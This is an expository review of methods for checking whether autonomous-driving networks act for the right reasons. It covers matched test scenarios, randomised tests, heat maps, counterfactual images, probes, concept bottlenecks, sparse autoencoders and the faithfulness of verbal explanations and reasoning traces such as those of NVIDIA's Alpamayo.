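Yang and colleagues also darkened the images to resemble night. In a second set of scenes, from Boston and Singapore, removing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening did. They treat this as a failure of invariance because lighting, in their view, shouldn't change what a driver does. That seems too strict, since careful drivers slow down in the dark. But three of the six models planned to go faster in the darkened scenes, one by 37 per cent, and it is hard to think of a good reason for that.

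Their results also show why collision counts can mislead. The model DiffusionDrive rarely reached the pedestrian, mainly because it planned to travel only half as far as the human driver had. SimLingo responded to pedestrians in more scenes than the other five models together, but it moved towards them more often than away. A test that rewarded any response would have ranked SimLingo first, even though it came dangerously close to pedestrians most often. SimLingo had trained only in simulation, so the switch to real images may have caused part of its trouble.

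Some of these findings need few scenes. Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 frames are enough to show that darkening moves a model's plan further than the pedestrian does. To tell whether a model responds to danger, an examiner needs hundreds of frames in which a response is necessary, and such moments are rare in recordings.

### The proposal to test cars as psychologists test minds

Pairs and grids produce a list of reactions. Psychologists use such reactions to build a model of the mind that predicts behaviour in situations they haven't tested. In their 2020 paper *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars*, Utesch, Brandies and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center proposed modelling driving networks in the same way.

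They point to the behaviourists, who studied the observable behaviour of animals and people and treated the brain as a black box, and to the cognitive psychologists who later used behavioural experiments to infer what happens inside it. Memory is their main example. Nobody can observe a memory directly, but psychologists varied what people had to learn, recorded what they recalled, and found that short-term memory has a small fixed capacity and that grouping digits makes a long number easier to remember. The resulting model predicts which passwords people will forget.

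For cars, Utesch and colleagues suggest showing the system traffic signs, lane markings and other road users with more and more of each object covered, and recording when it stops reacting correctly. For example, an examiner who found that a car recognises pedestrians only when it can see their legs could predict that it would miss pedestrians behind parked cars, low walls and hedges, without testing each separately.

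They add three other methods:

- **Penetration testing:** testers try to provoke errors as cheaply as possible, for instance with tape, mud or a torch.
- **Shadowing:** the software runs in a car that a human is driving, and engineers compare its decisions with the driver's.
- **Supervised driving:** the system drives in traffic with a human ready to take over.

Only the experiments and the penetration tests are much help with reasons, because in the other two nobody controls which cues appear together.

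The proposal had no experimental results to support it, and Utesch and colleagues said that studies would have to show whether the methods work. They also acknowledged that any model of a system's behaviour applies to only one software version, so they propose developing standard experiments that an examiner can repeat on the next version with little effort. A deeper difficulty is that an examiner may have to start again with each network, whereas psychologists can combine results from thousands of similar minds.

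### Automated search and causal graphs

People can design only so many scenarios, so developers use programs to search for ones in which the car fails. The program varies features such as the pedestrian's speed or the height of the sun, runs the simulation, and focuses the search on the values that brought the car closest to failing.

The result depends on what the program is searching for. Tian and colleagues searched for combinations of image changes that activated as many of a network's neurons as possible. For part of one network, 100 original images activated 46 per cent of the neurons. Applying one change at a time produced 7,000 images and raised the share to 75 per cent, while the guided search reached 88 per cent with 254 images. This search finds varied behaviour efficiently, but a set of images can activate every neuron and still never show a pedestrian without stripes.

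A search for collisions finds some crashes that no driver could avoid. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes earlier work by Han and Zhou, who used metamorphic relations to pick out the genuine faults among automatically generated extreme scenarios. Another method, Decictor, makes small changes to the surroundings that leave the best path unchanged, and looks for cases where the car no longer takes that path.

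To search for wrong reasons directly, a program could look for the settings s that maximise

D(s) = | A(r, u; s) − A(r, u′; s) |

which is the difference between the car's actions when only an irrelevant cue changes from u to u′. A large value is a failure of invariance, even if the car hits nothing in either run. A search that finds no large value is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program may have searched in the wrong place.

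A causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, helps to decide which cues the program or the examiner should vary. For the crossing, the graph has an arrow from the stripes to the pedestrian, because people choose marked places to cross, and another from the pedestrian to the neighbour's braking. Each of the three may also have an arrow to the test car's braking, and the test is meant to find out which of those arrows exist. Anything that causes the right cue, results from it or shares a cause with it will tend to appear with it in the training data, so the graph provides a list of likely shortcuts.

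The graph also shows why searching recordings for scenario 6 is a poor substitute for staging it. In a recording, a neighbour that slows on an unmarked road with no pedestrian in view is often reacting to a hidden pedestrian or another hazard the camera missed, so braking may be the right response. If the examiner stages the neighbour's braking on an open road, there is no hidden cause.

Li and colleagues used nearly the same method to work backwards from a driver's stop to its cause, removing road users one at a time. Their procedure always selects a cause, even if every effect is tiny. They also assumed that the cause was a vehicle or a pedestrian, and excluded recorded stops for signs and red lights from their evaluation. If a model had responded to stripes, the procedure would still have attributed the stop to a road user.

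### Unsuspected cues and combinations of cues

Matched scenarios generally have this weakness, because they test only the cues someone has listed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), for example, a language model proposes edits to road scenes, but a filter accepts only changes to traffic lights, pedestrians and stop signs. This restriction keeps the edits clean, but the tests could miss a car that copies its neighbour or stops for stripes.

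One response is to remove everything in the scene in turn, even if nobody suspects that it affects the driving. *What Do They See?* (2026) does this for recorded street scenes, producing one edited image for each object in the original. This catches unexpected objects but misses cues that aren't objects, such as the time of day or the car's own speed. Randomly varying the whole scene covers more cues but makes it less certain which one caused a change in behaviour. An examiner can also add to the list of suspected cues after every unexplained failure on the road, but even with all these methods the list will be incomplete.

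Each cue that can be present or absent doubles the number of possible scenarios, so ten cues give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. An examiner who is mainly concerned with pairs of cues, such as a pedestrian but no crossing stripes, doesn't need them all. With ten cues, six well-chosen scenarios can include all four combinations of presence and absence for every pair. These are enough to trigger a failure that depends on two cues, but not to identify which two, so the examiner would follow up a failure with matched pairs of scenarios. The six scenarios may miss failures that need three or more cues at once.

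### Artefacts of editing and simulation

The car may also respond to a flaw in the test scene. Any method that removes a pedestrian from an image has to invent the background behind her, which can leave a smudge. If the car then behaves differently, it may be reacting to the smudge rather than to the pedestrian's absence. A pedestrian pasted into a scene may likewise have an unnatural outline, and a car that brakes for the outline will seem to have passed a sensitivity test.

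*SparseWAM* (2026) warns that edits can fail unnoticed, for example by leaving the target partly visible or altering other road users. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) asked five people to rate the output of three removal tools on a scale of one to five. The tools averaged 3.40, 3.65 and 4.61, and the best one scored higher mainly because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers still had to discard some scenes, such as those in which the red glow of the tail lights remained after the vehicle had been removed.

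A separate detector and control edits can show how serious the problem is. Yang and colleagues used a separate detection program, which found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5 per cent of the edited ones. As a control, they also pasted the same kind of invented background onto empty road. This moved the plans by 5 to 17 per cent as much as removing a pedestrian did. An artefact of that size could explain a small response but not a large one.

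Fully simulated scenes have no smudges, but everything in them is artificial. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to real roads. The comparison within a pair is more reliable than the score itself, since both routes have the same unrealistic rendering. But a network may still treat rendered pedestrians differently from real ones. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses several simulators, and running the same pair in each can expose a response that depends on one simulator's graphics. The most convincing check is to repeat a few pairs on a track and see whether the car responds in the same way.

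### Hidden and randomised tests

Once a test is public, developers can train for it. The standard CARLA tests are fixed and few. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) lists 20 long routes, 36 medium ones and the 220 short routes of Bench2Drive. According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, researchers commonly train and test models on the same scenarios. The *Fail2Drive* rules forbid training on its scenarios, but the scenarios are public, so compliance depends on developers' honesty.

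It can be hard to tell whether training of this sort has improved the driving. Tian and colleagues retrained one of their networks on foggy and rainy images, and its error in fog fell from 0.18 to 0.10. The images used to test it afterwards were made with the same fog filter as the training images, so the network may have learned to drive in fog, or only to cope with that filter.

Utesch and colleagues note that candidates for the human driving test don't know its exact conditions and so have to prepare for every situation. As a remedy, an authority could likewise keep its scenarios secret, but the developer would know each scenario after its first use, because the car's own sensors record everything that happens on the track. Developers could also fairly complain about failing a requirement that nobody had told them about.

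Random selection handles both problems better. The authority publishes the rules and the whole family of scenarios, for instance all eight versions of the crossing with any layout, traffic and weather in the operational design domain, and draws the test at random on the day. If a shortcut makes a car fail in 5 per cent of the family, 59 independent draws will include at least one failure with a probability of 95 per cent, because the chance of passing all 59 is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.05. If the shortcut causes failure in only 1 per cent, reaching the same probability takes 299 draws. Running this many tests is practical in simulation but not on a track, so track tests will mostly miss rare failures.

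Developers would train on the published family of scenarios. This does no harm for the cues that the family varies, because the most reliable way to pass a random mixture of the eight crossings is to stop for pedestrians and ignore the other cues. But a car could still learn to rely on a cue that stays the same throughout. If every dummy pedestrian wears the same jacket, a car can pass by learning to stop for the jacket, so the authority has to vary its props as well as its scenes.

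## Explanations drawn from the network: heat maps, altered images and decoded concepts

If a car stops for a test dummy only because of its jacket, it will fail when the examiner changes the jacket, but the examiner has to think of trying that. Explanation methods might suggest such cues, because they start from the trained network instead of the examiner's guesses. They help only if they are faithful, meaning that they identify what actually produced the behaviour. Faithfulness is hard to judge by eye, because any method that highlights the pedestrian in a picture of a crossing will look convincing, whether or not the network responded to her.

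### Heat maps from gradients

A heat map colours the parts of a camera image that matter most to the network's output. If the network gives output y for an image x, the simplest version is the gradient,

E(x) = ∂y/∂x

which has one value for each pixel. Like the derivative in Ross and colleagues' penalty, it measures the effect of a slight change to that pixel.

As they noted, this effect can be tiny even for a relevant pixel when the network is confident, so it can be a poor guide to what caused the decision. For example, a network might score its evidence for a pedestrian as a number p between 0 and 1, and stop with probability 1/(1 + e^(6 − 12p)). It would stop 0.2 per cent of the time without a pedestrian and 99.8 per cent of the time with one in plain view (p = 1), so the stop would be almost entirely due to her. Yet the gradient with respect to p is only 0.03 when she is in plain view,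 compared with 3 when she is half hidden (p = 0.5), so the map would be about a hundred times fainter when she is easier to see.

Researchers call this saturation. A method called integrated gradients deals with it by adding up the gradients on the way from a neutral image x̄, often a black one, to the real image:

E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂y(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, this credits the pedestrian with the whole increase in the probability of stopping. But the result depends on the neutral image. With a black one, x − x̄ is close to zero wherever the real image is dark, so a pedestrian in black clothes would get almost no credit. Another common method, Grad-CAM, produces a coarser map because it computes gradients at the last convolutional layer, where the network has already combined pixels into larger patterns.

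Even an accurate heat map shows only a location. A bright patch over a pedestrian could mean that the network responds to her, her jacket or the stripes under her feet. Many maps also drop the sign of the gradient, so they don't distinguish a cue for stopping from a cue for driving on. That would be a serious omission for a model like SimLingo, which moved towards pedestrians more often than away from them in Yang and colleagues' tests.

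### Shifting and masking the highlighted regions

Testing whether a highlighted region affects the driving requires changing that region in the image. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) did this in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, using PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that had learned from human drivers to steer by a front camera. They built their map from activations, which measure how strongly each part of the network responds to an image, instead of gradients. They averaged the activations in each layer, enlarged the result to the size of the layer below and multiplied the two, repeating this down to the original image. The map highlighted lane lines and, on roads without lines, the parked cars or grass at the edge. It did not highlight a crosswalk line running across the road.

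A strong activation doesn't necessarily influence the output, so they tested the map on 200 images. They first moved only the highlighted regions sideways, with a margin of 30 pixels around them, and then only the background. Moving the highlighted regions changed the steering nearly as much as moving the whole image, and moving the background changed it much less.

This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together control the steering, but it doesn't show which of them does. In a scene with both a lane line and a row of parked cars, the network could be following either. The results are also medians, which can hide individual images in which the background mattered. PilotNet only steers, so it was right to ignore the crosswalk line, but the test doesn't show how a car would decide to stop.

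**Attention maps** seem to offer a more direct view. Many networks compute attention weights, which set how much of the information from each part of the image goes into the next calculation. In the model that Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained to steer, the image features formed a grid of 200 locations, each with the weight

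αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

where eᵢ is a learned score for location i. The weights add up to 1. Because the network itself uses these weights, a map of them is part of the calculation and not a reconstruction made afterwards. But later layers can still ignore what the attention lets through. Kim and Canny observed that such a network will attend to trees and bushes where road signs often stand, much as a driver glances at something to find out what it is.

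They therefore grouped the attended areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. In two sets of recordings, 62 and 58 per cent of the blobs made no significant difference, so most of the areas highlighted on the original map did not explain the prediction. The researchers deleted these blobs from the map.

As with other edited images, the network may react to the black patch itself. Masking one region at a time can also miss cues that can substitute for each other. A car that can follow either the left or the right lane line will steer well with either one covered, so both lines might seem irrelevant.

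Attention is no easier to interpret in newer models. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) compared the visual attention of driving vision-language models with and without counterfactual reasoning, in which the model considers what would have happened if the cause of an accident had been absent. The attention patterns did not differ meaningfully, and the paper presents this as a sign that the reasoning runs independently of the visual evidence. But the reasoning changed which actions the models favoured. An attention map can therefore look the same while the decision changes, which limits how well it can explain either decision.

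### Images altered until the decision changes

A counterfactual image answers a different question. A heat map marks where the network is sensitive, whereas a counterfactual image shows a change to the scene that would have led to another decision. In outline, a program looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ being realistic

where f is the decision and d measures how much the image has changed. Without the requirement of realism, the program would often find a faint pattern of noise that flips the decision but means nothing to a person.

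Two methods designed for street scenes come from overlapping teams at the French laboratory Valeo.ai and its partners. *STEEX*, by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, uses a generator that produces a photorealistic image from a map of labelled regions, such as road, car or pedestrian. *OCTET*, by Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2022), builds the scene from separate objects. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021, since updated), STEEX changes the style of a scene but keeps its structure, while OCTET can also move objects.

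Suppose a network stops for a pedestrian on a striped crossing, and the smallest change to the image that makes it drive on is fading the stripes, with the pedestrian still in place. The network has then failed the invariance condition, and the altered image shows that its decision depended on the stripes. A heat map would probably highlight the same part of the road whether the network was responding to the stripes or to the pedestrian. Unlike with matched scenarios, a program chooses the change, so this method can reveal a cue nobody had listed.

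*Making Heads or Tails* describes counterfactual explanations as faithful by design because they use the original model's own output. This is correct in that the network's output does change when it receives the altered image, but a person still has to work out which part of the alteration mattered. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, warns that existing methods often mix several changes together, which makes it hard to tell what shifted the prediction.

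*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) compares its proposed method, TIME, with STEEX on a network that chooses between moving forward and stopping. TIME flipped 81.8 per cent of the decisions and STEEX 99.5 per cent. TIME needs no access to the inside of the network, which would suit an outside examiner, but it altered most of the image in these scenes. The paper concludes that complex scenes need specialised methods. A high flip rate is not enough, since a program could flip nearly every decision by replacing the whole scene.

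The 2023 conference version of *OCTET* points out that driving decisions also depend on many things at once, including other road users, markings, lights and visibility. Several different small changes may flip the same decision. If the program turns a red light green and the car drives on, the examiner learns that the light matters but learns nothing about pedestrians. A generator that keeps the structure of the scene can't remove a pedestrian, so its images can never show that she was the cause. With OCTET, users can ask about a chosen object, and Zemni and colleagues report a user study in which such images helped people anticipate failures and find biases.

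### Information a network holds and information it uses

The methods so far change or highlight parts of the image. Others try to read what the network has made of the image. A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on the network's internal activations h, for instance to tell whether a pedestrian is present:

P(pedestrian | h) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training the probe sets its parameters w and b without changing the driving network. If the probe is accurate on new scenes, the activations contain information about pedestrians, but this does not show whether the car's driving depends on that information.

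The simplest possible case has two internal numbers, h₁ for the pedestrian and h₂ for the stripes, and a final layer that computes

braking = 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂

A probe could read the pedestrian from h₁ perfectly, but the car would still brake only for stripes. In *Fail2Drive*, TransFuser++ showed a similar gap between detection and planning on the blocked road.

To tell the difference, an engineer changes the internal state and runs the rest of the network:

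h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction in the activations that stands for the pedestrian, and α sets the size of the change. In the two-number example, raising h₁ leaves the braking at the same level, which exposes the shortcut. The result is harder to interpret in a real network. A large α can push the network into a state that no road scene would produce. And since pedestrians and stripes usually appear together in the training data, the direction a probe finds for one may partly stand for the other. A sensible control is to change the state by the same amount in random directions, which should affect the braking much less.

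Concept bottlenecks avoid the question by design, because they force all the information for the decision through a layer of named concepts. However, a concept may not respond to the thing it is named after.

### A concept bottleneck on a real car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tried this on a real vehicle from the company Motional. Its planner had learned from 80 hours of human driving. It received a list of the objects around the car, not camera images, proposed several paths and gave each a reward for how human it looked. The researchers replaced the layer that calculated the reward with a concept classifier C and a new reward layer R′:

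r′ = R′(C(z))

where z is the network's internal summary of the scene and one proposed path. They trained C on scenario labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and R′ on the original planner's choices. In simulation, the altered planner's driving scores stayed within 1 per cent of the original's. The concepts were less accurate, with an average precision of 23 per cent and a recall of 77 per cent. On average, then, more than three quarters of a concept's detections were false alarms.

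They then tested the car on a closed course and a private lot, with the concept probabilities on a screen. Three situations stood out.

The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area, and the safety driver assumed the area was the reason. The screen instead showed "close to another vehicle". After the driver moved the car away from the parked vehicles, the probability fell and the car drove on. This supports the explanation on the screen, although the move may also have changed the car's position relative to the pick-up area.

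The car braked next to a traffic cone while the probability of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, though no vehicle was there. When Kenny and colleagues removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with a similar speed profile. This matched test rules out the cone as the cause, but it doesn't show what the planner had responded to. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain why the network recognises a concept.

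The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The team later found that the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based system had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

The cyclist case is the clearest example in this literature of why Braisher's question matters for a real vehicle. An examiner at the roadside would have recorded a series of passes. The car as a whole did respond to the cyclist, so it may have stopped for the right reason, but the passes were evidence about the backup system, not the learned planner. The low reading alone would not have been conclusive, because the concept classifier makes many mistakes, but it gave the team reason to look further and the driver reason to approach more slowly.

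The researchers also showed reconstructions of these events to 120 people online. Those who saw the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's first, mistaken belief than those who saw generic ones (3.37 against 5.46 on average). This shows that the explanations change people's minds, but they do so for the better only if they are correct, and the researchers tested that on the car in only three situations.

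### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and bottlenecks require someone to choose the concepts beforehand. Sparse autoencoders look for them without labels. Single neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations x as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x, k)), x̂ = W_dec z

TopK keeps only the k largest values, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. People then look at the scenes in which a feature is strongest and try to name the feature.

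*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* applies this to a small planner that receives one camera image, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go straight, left or right. The features fell into four groups, which matched the instruction with 98.3 per cent accuracy. Because the instruction is one of the planner's inputs, this match is weak evidence of what the network perceives. A more useful test combined 9,000 images with different instructions and past motions to see what made the features vary. The instruction accounted for 26 per cent of the variation, past motion for 24 and the image alone for 14. Interactions that involved the image added 18.5 per cent.

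The researchers then edited images and kept the other inputs fixed. In one scene, changing a green light to red changed the plan from driving forward to a full stop. They also directly amplified each of the features that had reacted most to such edits and measured the planned braking. The braking changed in the direction they expected in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The correlation between a feature's reaction to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so either one explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in the other.

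These results measure the gap between the information a driving network holds and the information it uses. When features are changed one at a time, many that react to a red light have little effect on braking, or the wrong effect. But the planner may spread a cue over many features, in which case changing one at a time underestimates the cue's importance. The researchers call the effects moderate, and they tested only open-loop plans.

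They believed theirs was the first use of sparse autoencoders on end-to-end driving. For vision-language-action models, they cited 2026 work by Swann and colleagues on robot manipulation, in which individual features could steer the robot's movements. Moving a robot arm is very different from driving in traffic, so the result mainly shows that the technique can work on this type of model.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

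Before relying on a heat map, an examiner should know whether it depends on the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels, which have no real connection to the images, until it has memorised them, and compares its map with the original network's. A map that explains what a network has learned should look different in both tests.

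Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same maps after the researchers randomised the weights, and so did a combination of it with Grad-CAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. At a crossing, such a map would outline the pedestrian even if the network had never learned to drive. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map, a change that a viewer could easily miss.

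In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the outcome of the check depends on the images. If a picture contains a single centred object, the map from an untrained network may highlight that object too, so similar maps don't prove that the method is at fault. They joined pairs of pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted just the espresso in the trained network but both pictures in the untrained ones, so it passed. They concluded that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

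Both sides seem partly right. If a map stays the same on driving scenes when the network's weights are randomised, it is poor evidence until the developer shows that the scenes are the reason. But passing the check proves little, because a method that produced different random noise for every network would also pass. Researchers still use it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended it to networks that detect objects such as cars and pedestrians. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and took the large change in the maps as a sign that they highlight the parts of the image the model relies on, but the check cannot establish that.

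### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A map can pass these checks and still fail to reveal a shortcut that the examiner does not already suspect, which is the task for which an examiner most needs it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in the training data of networks that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that lacked it. This switched more than 85 per cent of predictions to the class associated with the shortcut, compared with fewer than 10 per cent for normal networks.

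When the image contained the tag and the researchers knew to look for it, heat maps usually highlighted it. Three results are less encouraging:

- On images without the tag, the maps did not reliably reveal that anything was wrong with the network.
- On images with the tag, the maps often highlighted it even in networks that ignored it.
- Reliance on the blurred background was hard to detect with any of the heat maps.

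In driving, cues such as the time of day or the weather are more like the blur than the tag, because they affect the whole image rather than one part of it.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for networks that relied on a shortcut:

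| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who knew what to look for and saw scores for named concepts tended to reject the faulty network. An approval officer who doesn't yet suspect a shortcut is in the same position as the participants who didn't know what to look for.

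*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some kinds of explanation may be effective against unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation, based on how the explanations from networks that rely on a shortcut compare with those from networks that don't. That is a reasonable way to rank methods in a laboratory, but an examiner has only the car that the developer submitted, with no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

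### Correct actions with wrong reasons

In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (May 2026), Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues try to score reasons directly. They trained a network on dashboard images with human labels for 4 actions and 21 reasons. Their Joint F1 score gives credit only when the action and its reason are both correct. The score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.487 over the test images.

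In one of their examples, under the heading "correct action with wrong reasoning", the network correctly selected a right turn but output the reason "no lane on the right", which would be a reason not to turn right. A Grad-CAM map highlighted a prohibition sign and a street sign. The researchers also show the reverse, where the network correctly identified an obstacle on the left but still selected a left turn.

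The researchers take the score to mean that the network made the correct decision for the correct reason in 48.73 per cent of cases. But F1 gives partial credit, so an image with one correct pair and one wrong one can score 0.5, and the average is not a share of cases. More importantly, the network chooses the action first and passes it to the part that selects a reason, so the reason can't have caused the action. That part works partly backwards from the action. When the researchers trained it alone, it scored 0.607 with the true actions as input and 0.542 with predicted ones, which suggests that knowing what the driver did makes the human-labelled reason easier to guess.

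The network may therefore have turned right because of the wrong cue, or it may have used the correct cue and then selected the wrong label. The heat map doesn't settle this either, because it gives equal weight to the action and the reason. Covering the two signs and running the network again would have been a better test. The same doubt applies to the cases that scored well, since a reason that matches the human label may have played no part in the decision.

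### What each method could add to an approval file

All the methods can suggest a cue to test, but none is enough to show that the car acted for the right reason. In each case, the convincing evidence came from changing something and observing how the car drove, as when Motional's team removed the cone. A developer who submits an explanation should therefore also submit the result of such a change.

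| Method | Possible contribution | Check that should accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient or attention map | Points to parts of the scene worth testing | Randomise the weights to see whether the map changes, then mask or shift the highlighted regions |
| Counterfactual image | Shows one specific change that flips the decision | Look for unintended changes in the image, then repeat the intended one alone in simulation or on a track |
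| Probe | Shows whether the network registers something, such as a pedestrian | Change the internal state and measure the driving, with random changes as a control |
| Concept bottleneck | Provides a running record of the concepts behind each decision | Report the accuracy of each concept on new scenes, and change the real scene to test surprising readings |
| Sparse autoencoder | Suggests cues that nobody had named | Edit the image and steer the feature, then compare the effects in closed-loop driving |

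Negative results from probes can be more informative than positive ones. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, but if even a powerful probe can't detect the pedestrian from the activations on which the plan depends, the network is unlikely to be stopping because of her.

Most of these checks need access to the network's weights or activations, so the developer will usually have to run them. The examiner can still choose the scenes, which prevents the developer from submitting only favourable examples. The developer would also have to repeat the checks for each new version of the network.

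## Explanations in words and reasoning traces

Several developers now build systems that explain their own driving in sentences such as "the car stopped because a pedestrian was stepping onto the crossing". Anyone can understand such a sentence, whereas few people who have to judge a car's behaviour can interpret a network's activations. How much the sentence reveals about why the car stopped depends first on how it was generated.

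### Explanations from the driving model and from an onlooker

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes introspective explanations from rationalisations. An introspective explanation draws on the driving system's internal state. A rationalisation justifies the behaviour afterwards, and someone who sees only the scene and the action can write one.

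Their own system was a compromise in which one network controlled the car and a second wrote the explanations while attending to the same parts of the image. This tied the explanations only loosely to the controller, because an attention map shows which parts of the image a network attended to but not what caused the car's action. The second network also learned to give reasons from explanations written by people who had watched recordings of human drivers and described why they thought each driver had acted.

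*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a case in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph speed sign, and a Tesla read the sign as 85 and accelerated. An explanation based on the car's own reading ("the limit is 85, accelerating") would have shown passengers what had gone wrong. But an onlooker who read the sign correctly would have had to guess at another reason, such as a clear road ahead.

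Wayve's LINGO-1, announced in 2023, commented on driving and answered questions about it, but did not drive. In LINGO-2, which followed in 2024, a single model produced both the planned path and the commentary. Sharing a model allows the commentary to reflect the driving decision but doesn't guarantee that it will, and Wayve acknowledged that it still had to measure how well LINGO-2's explanations matched its decisions.

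### Four combinations of action and explanation

Atakishiyev and colleagues selected six clips of real and simulated driving, each 4 to 12 seconds long, and asked the vision-language model Video-LLaVA questions about them. They sorted the possible outcomes into four combinations:

| | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct action** | The car drives properly and the answer fits the scene, as in three of the clips | The car turns right. Asked why it is turning left, the model answers that it is avoiding oncoming traffic |
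| **Incorrect action** | The car runs a red light, and the model answers that it should have stopped (a hypothetical example) | The car runs a red light, and the model answers that the light had turned green |

They consider an incorrect action with an incorrect explanation the worst combination, which is reasonable from a passenger's point of view. For an examiner, however, a correct action with a plausible explanation is the hardest to check. In the other three combinations, the recording shows that something is wrong, because the light was red or the car turned the other way. When the action and the explanation both fit the scene, nothing in the recording gives the examiner a reason to look further.

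"Correct" in this table means only that the explanation fits the scene. If a car stops because of painted stripes but the explanation cites the pedestrian crossing on them, the stop and the explanation both count as correct.

Video-LLaVA receives only the video and the question. If two cars stop in the same way in the same scene but respond to different cues, the model is equally likely to give any particular explanation for either car. Its explanations therefore have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and even a thousand of them would give the examiner no evidence about why the car stopped.

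Video-LLaVA wrongly answered that the light had turned green, but this didn't show that the car had misread the light, because Video-LLaVA is separate from the driving system. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that wrong answers could alert passengers to a malfunction, but the malfunction may be in the explainer rather than the car.

### How NVIDIA trains Alpamayo to write reasons

A reasoning trace should be better evidence, because the driving model itself writes it before planning. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write such traces, and NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) claims that the traces make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable". The technical report *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that receives camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short text linking a driving decision to its causes, and then plans the next 6.4 seconds.

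The training examples need reasons, but the recordings don't include what the drivers were thinking, so human labellers inferred the reasons in two steps. They first watched the two seconds before a decision and listed what might have influenced it, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light. They then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did, chose the decision from a fixed list, and wrote a trace that used only causes from the first step. This kept them from explaining a decision by something that happened later, a fault that NVIDIA's researchers had found in earlier datasets. GPT-5 labelled most of the data in a similar way, and traces verified by people were to make up about a tenth of it.

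The procedure produces sensible labels. Its structured traces scored 132.8 per cent higher than free-form ones on whether the stated cause explained the decision. GPT-5 did the scoring, and its results agreed with human judgements 92 per cent of the time. But the labels are still what Kim and colleagues call rationalisations, because an onlooker wrote them about somebody else's driving.

The labelling rules also determine which cause goes into the trace. If a car is waiting behind another at a red light, labellers should name the car in front and not the light. That fairly describes why the driver stopped, but a model that had learned to stop only for queues would produce the same trace as one that also responds to red lights.

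The model first learns to imitate the traces and the driving together. The quantity to minimise is

L = −log π(T, a | x) = −log π(T | x) − log π(a | x, T)

where π is the probability the model assigns, x the images and recent motion, T the labelled trace and a the driver's recorded controls. The first term rewards writing what the labeller wrote, and the second rewards driving as the human drove.

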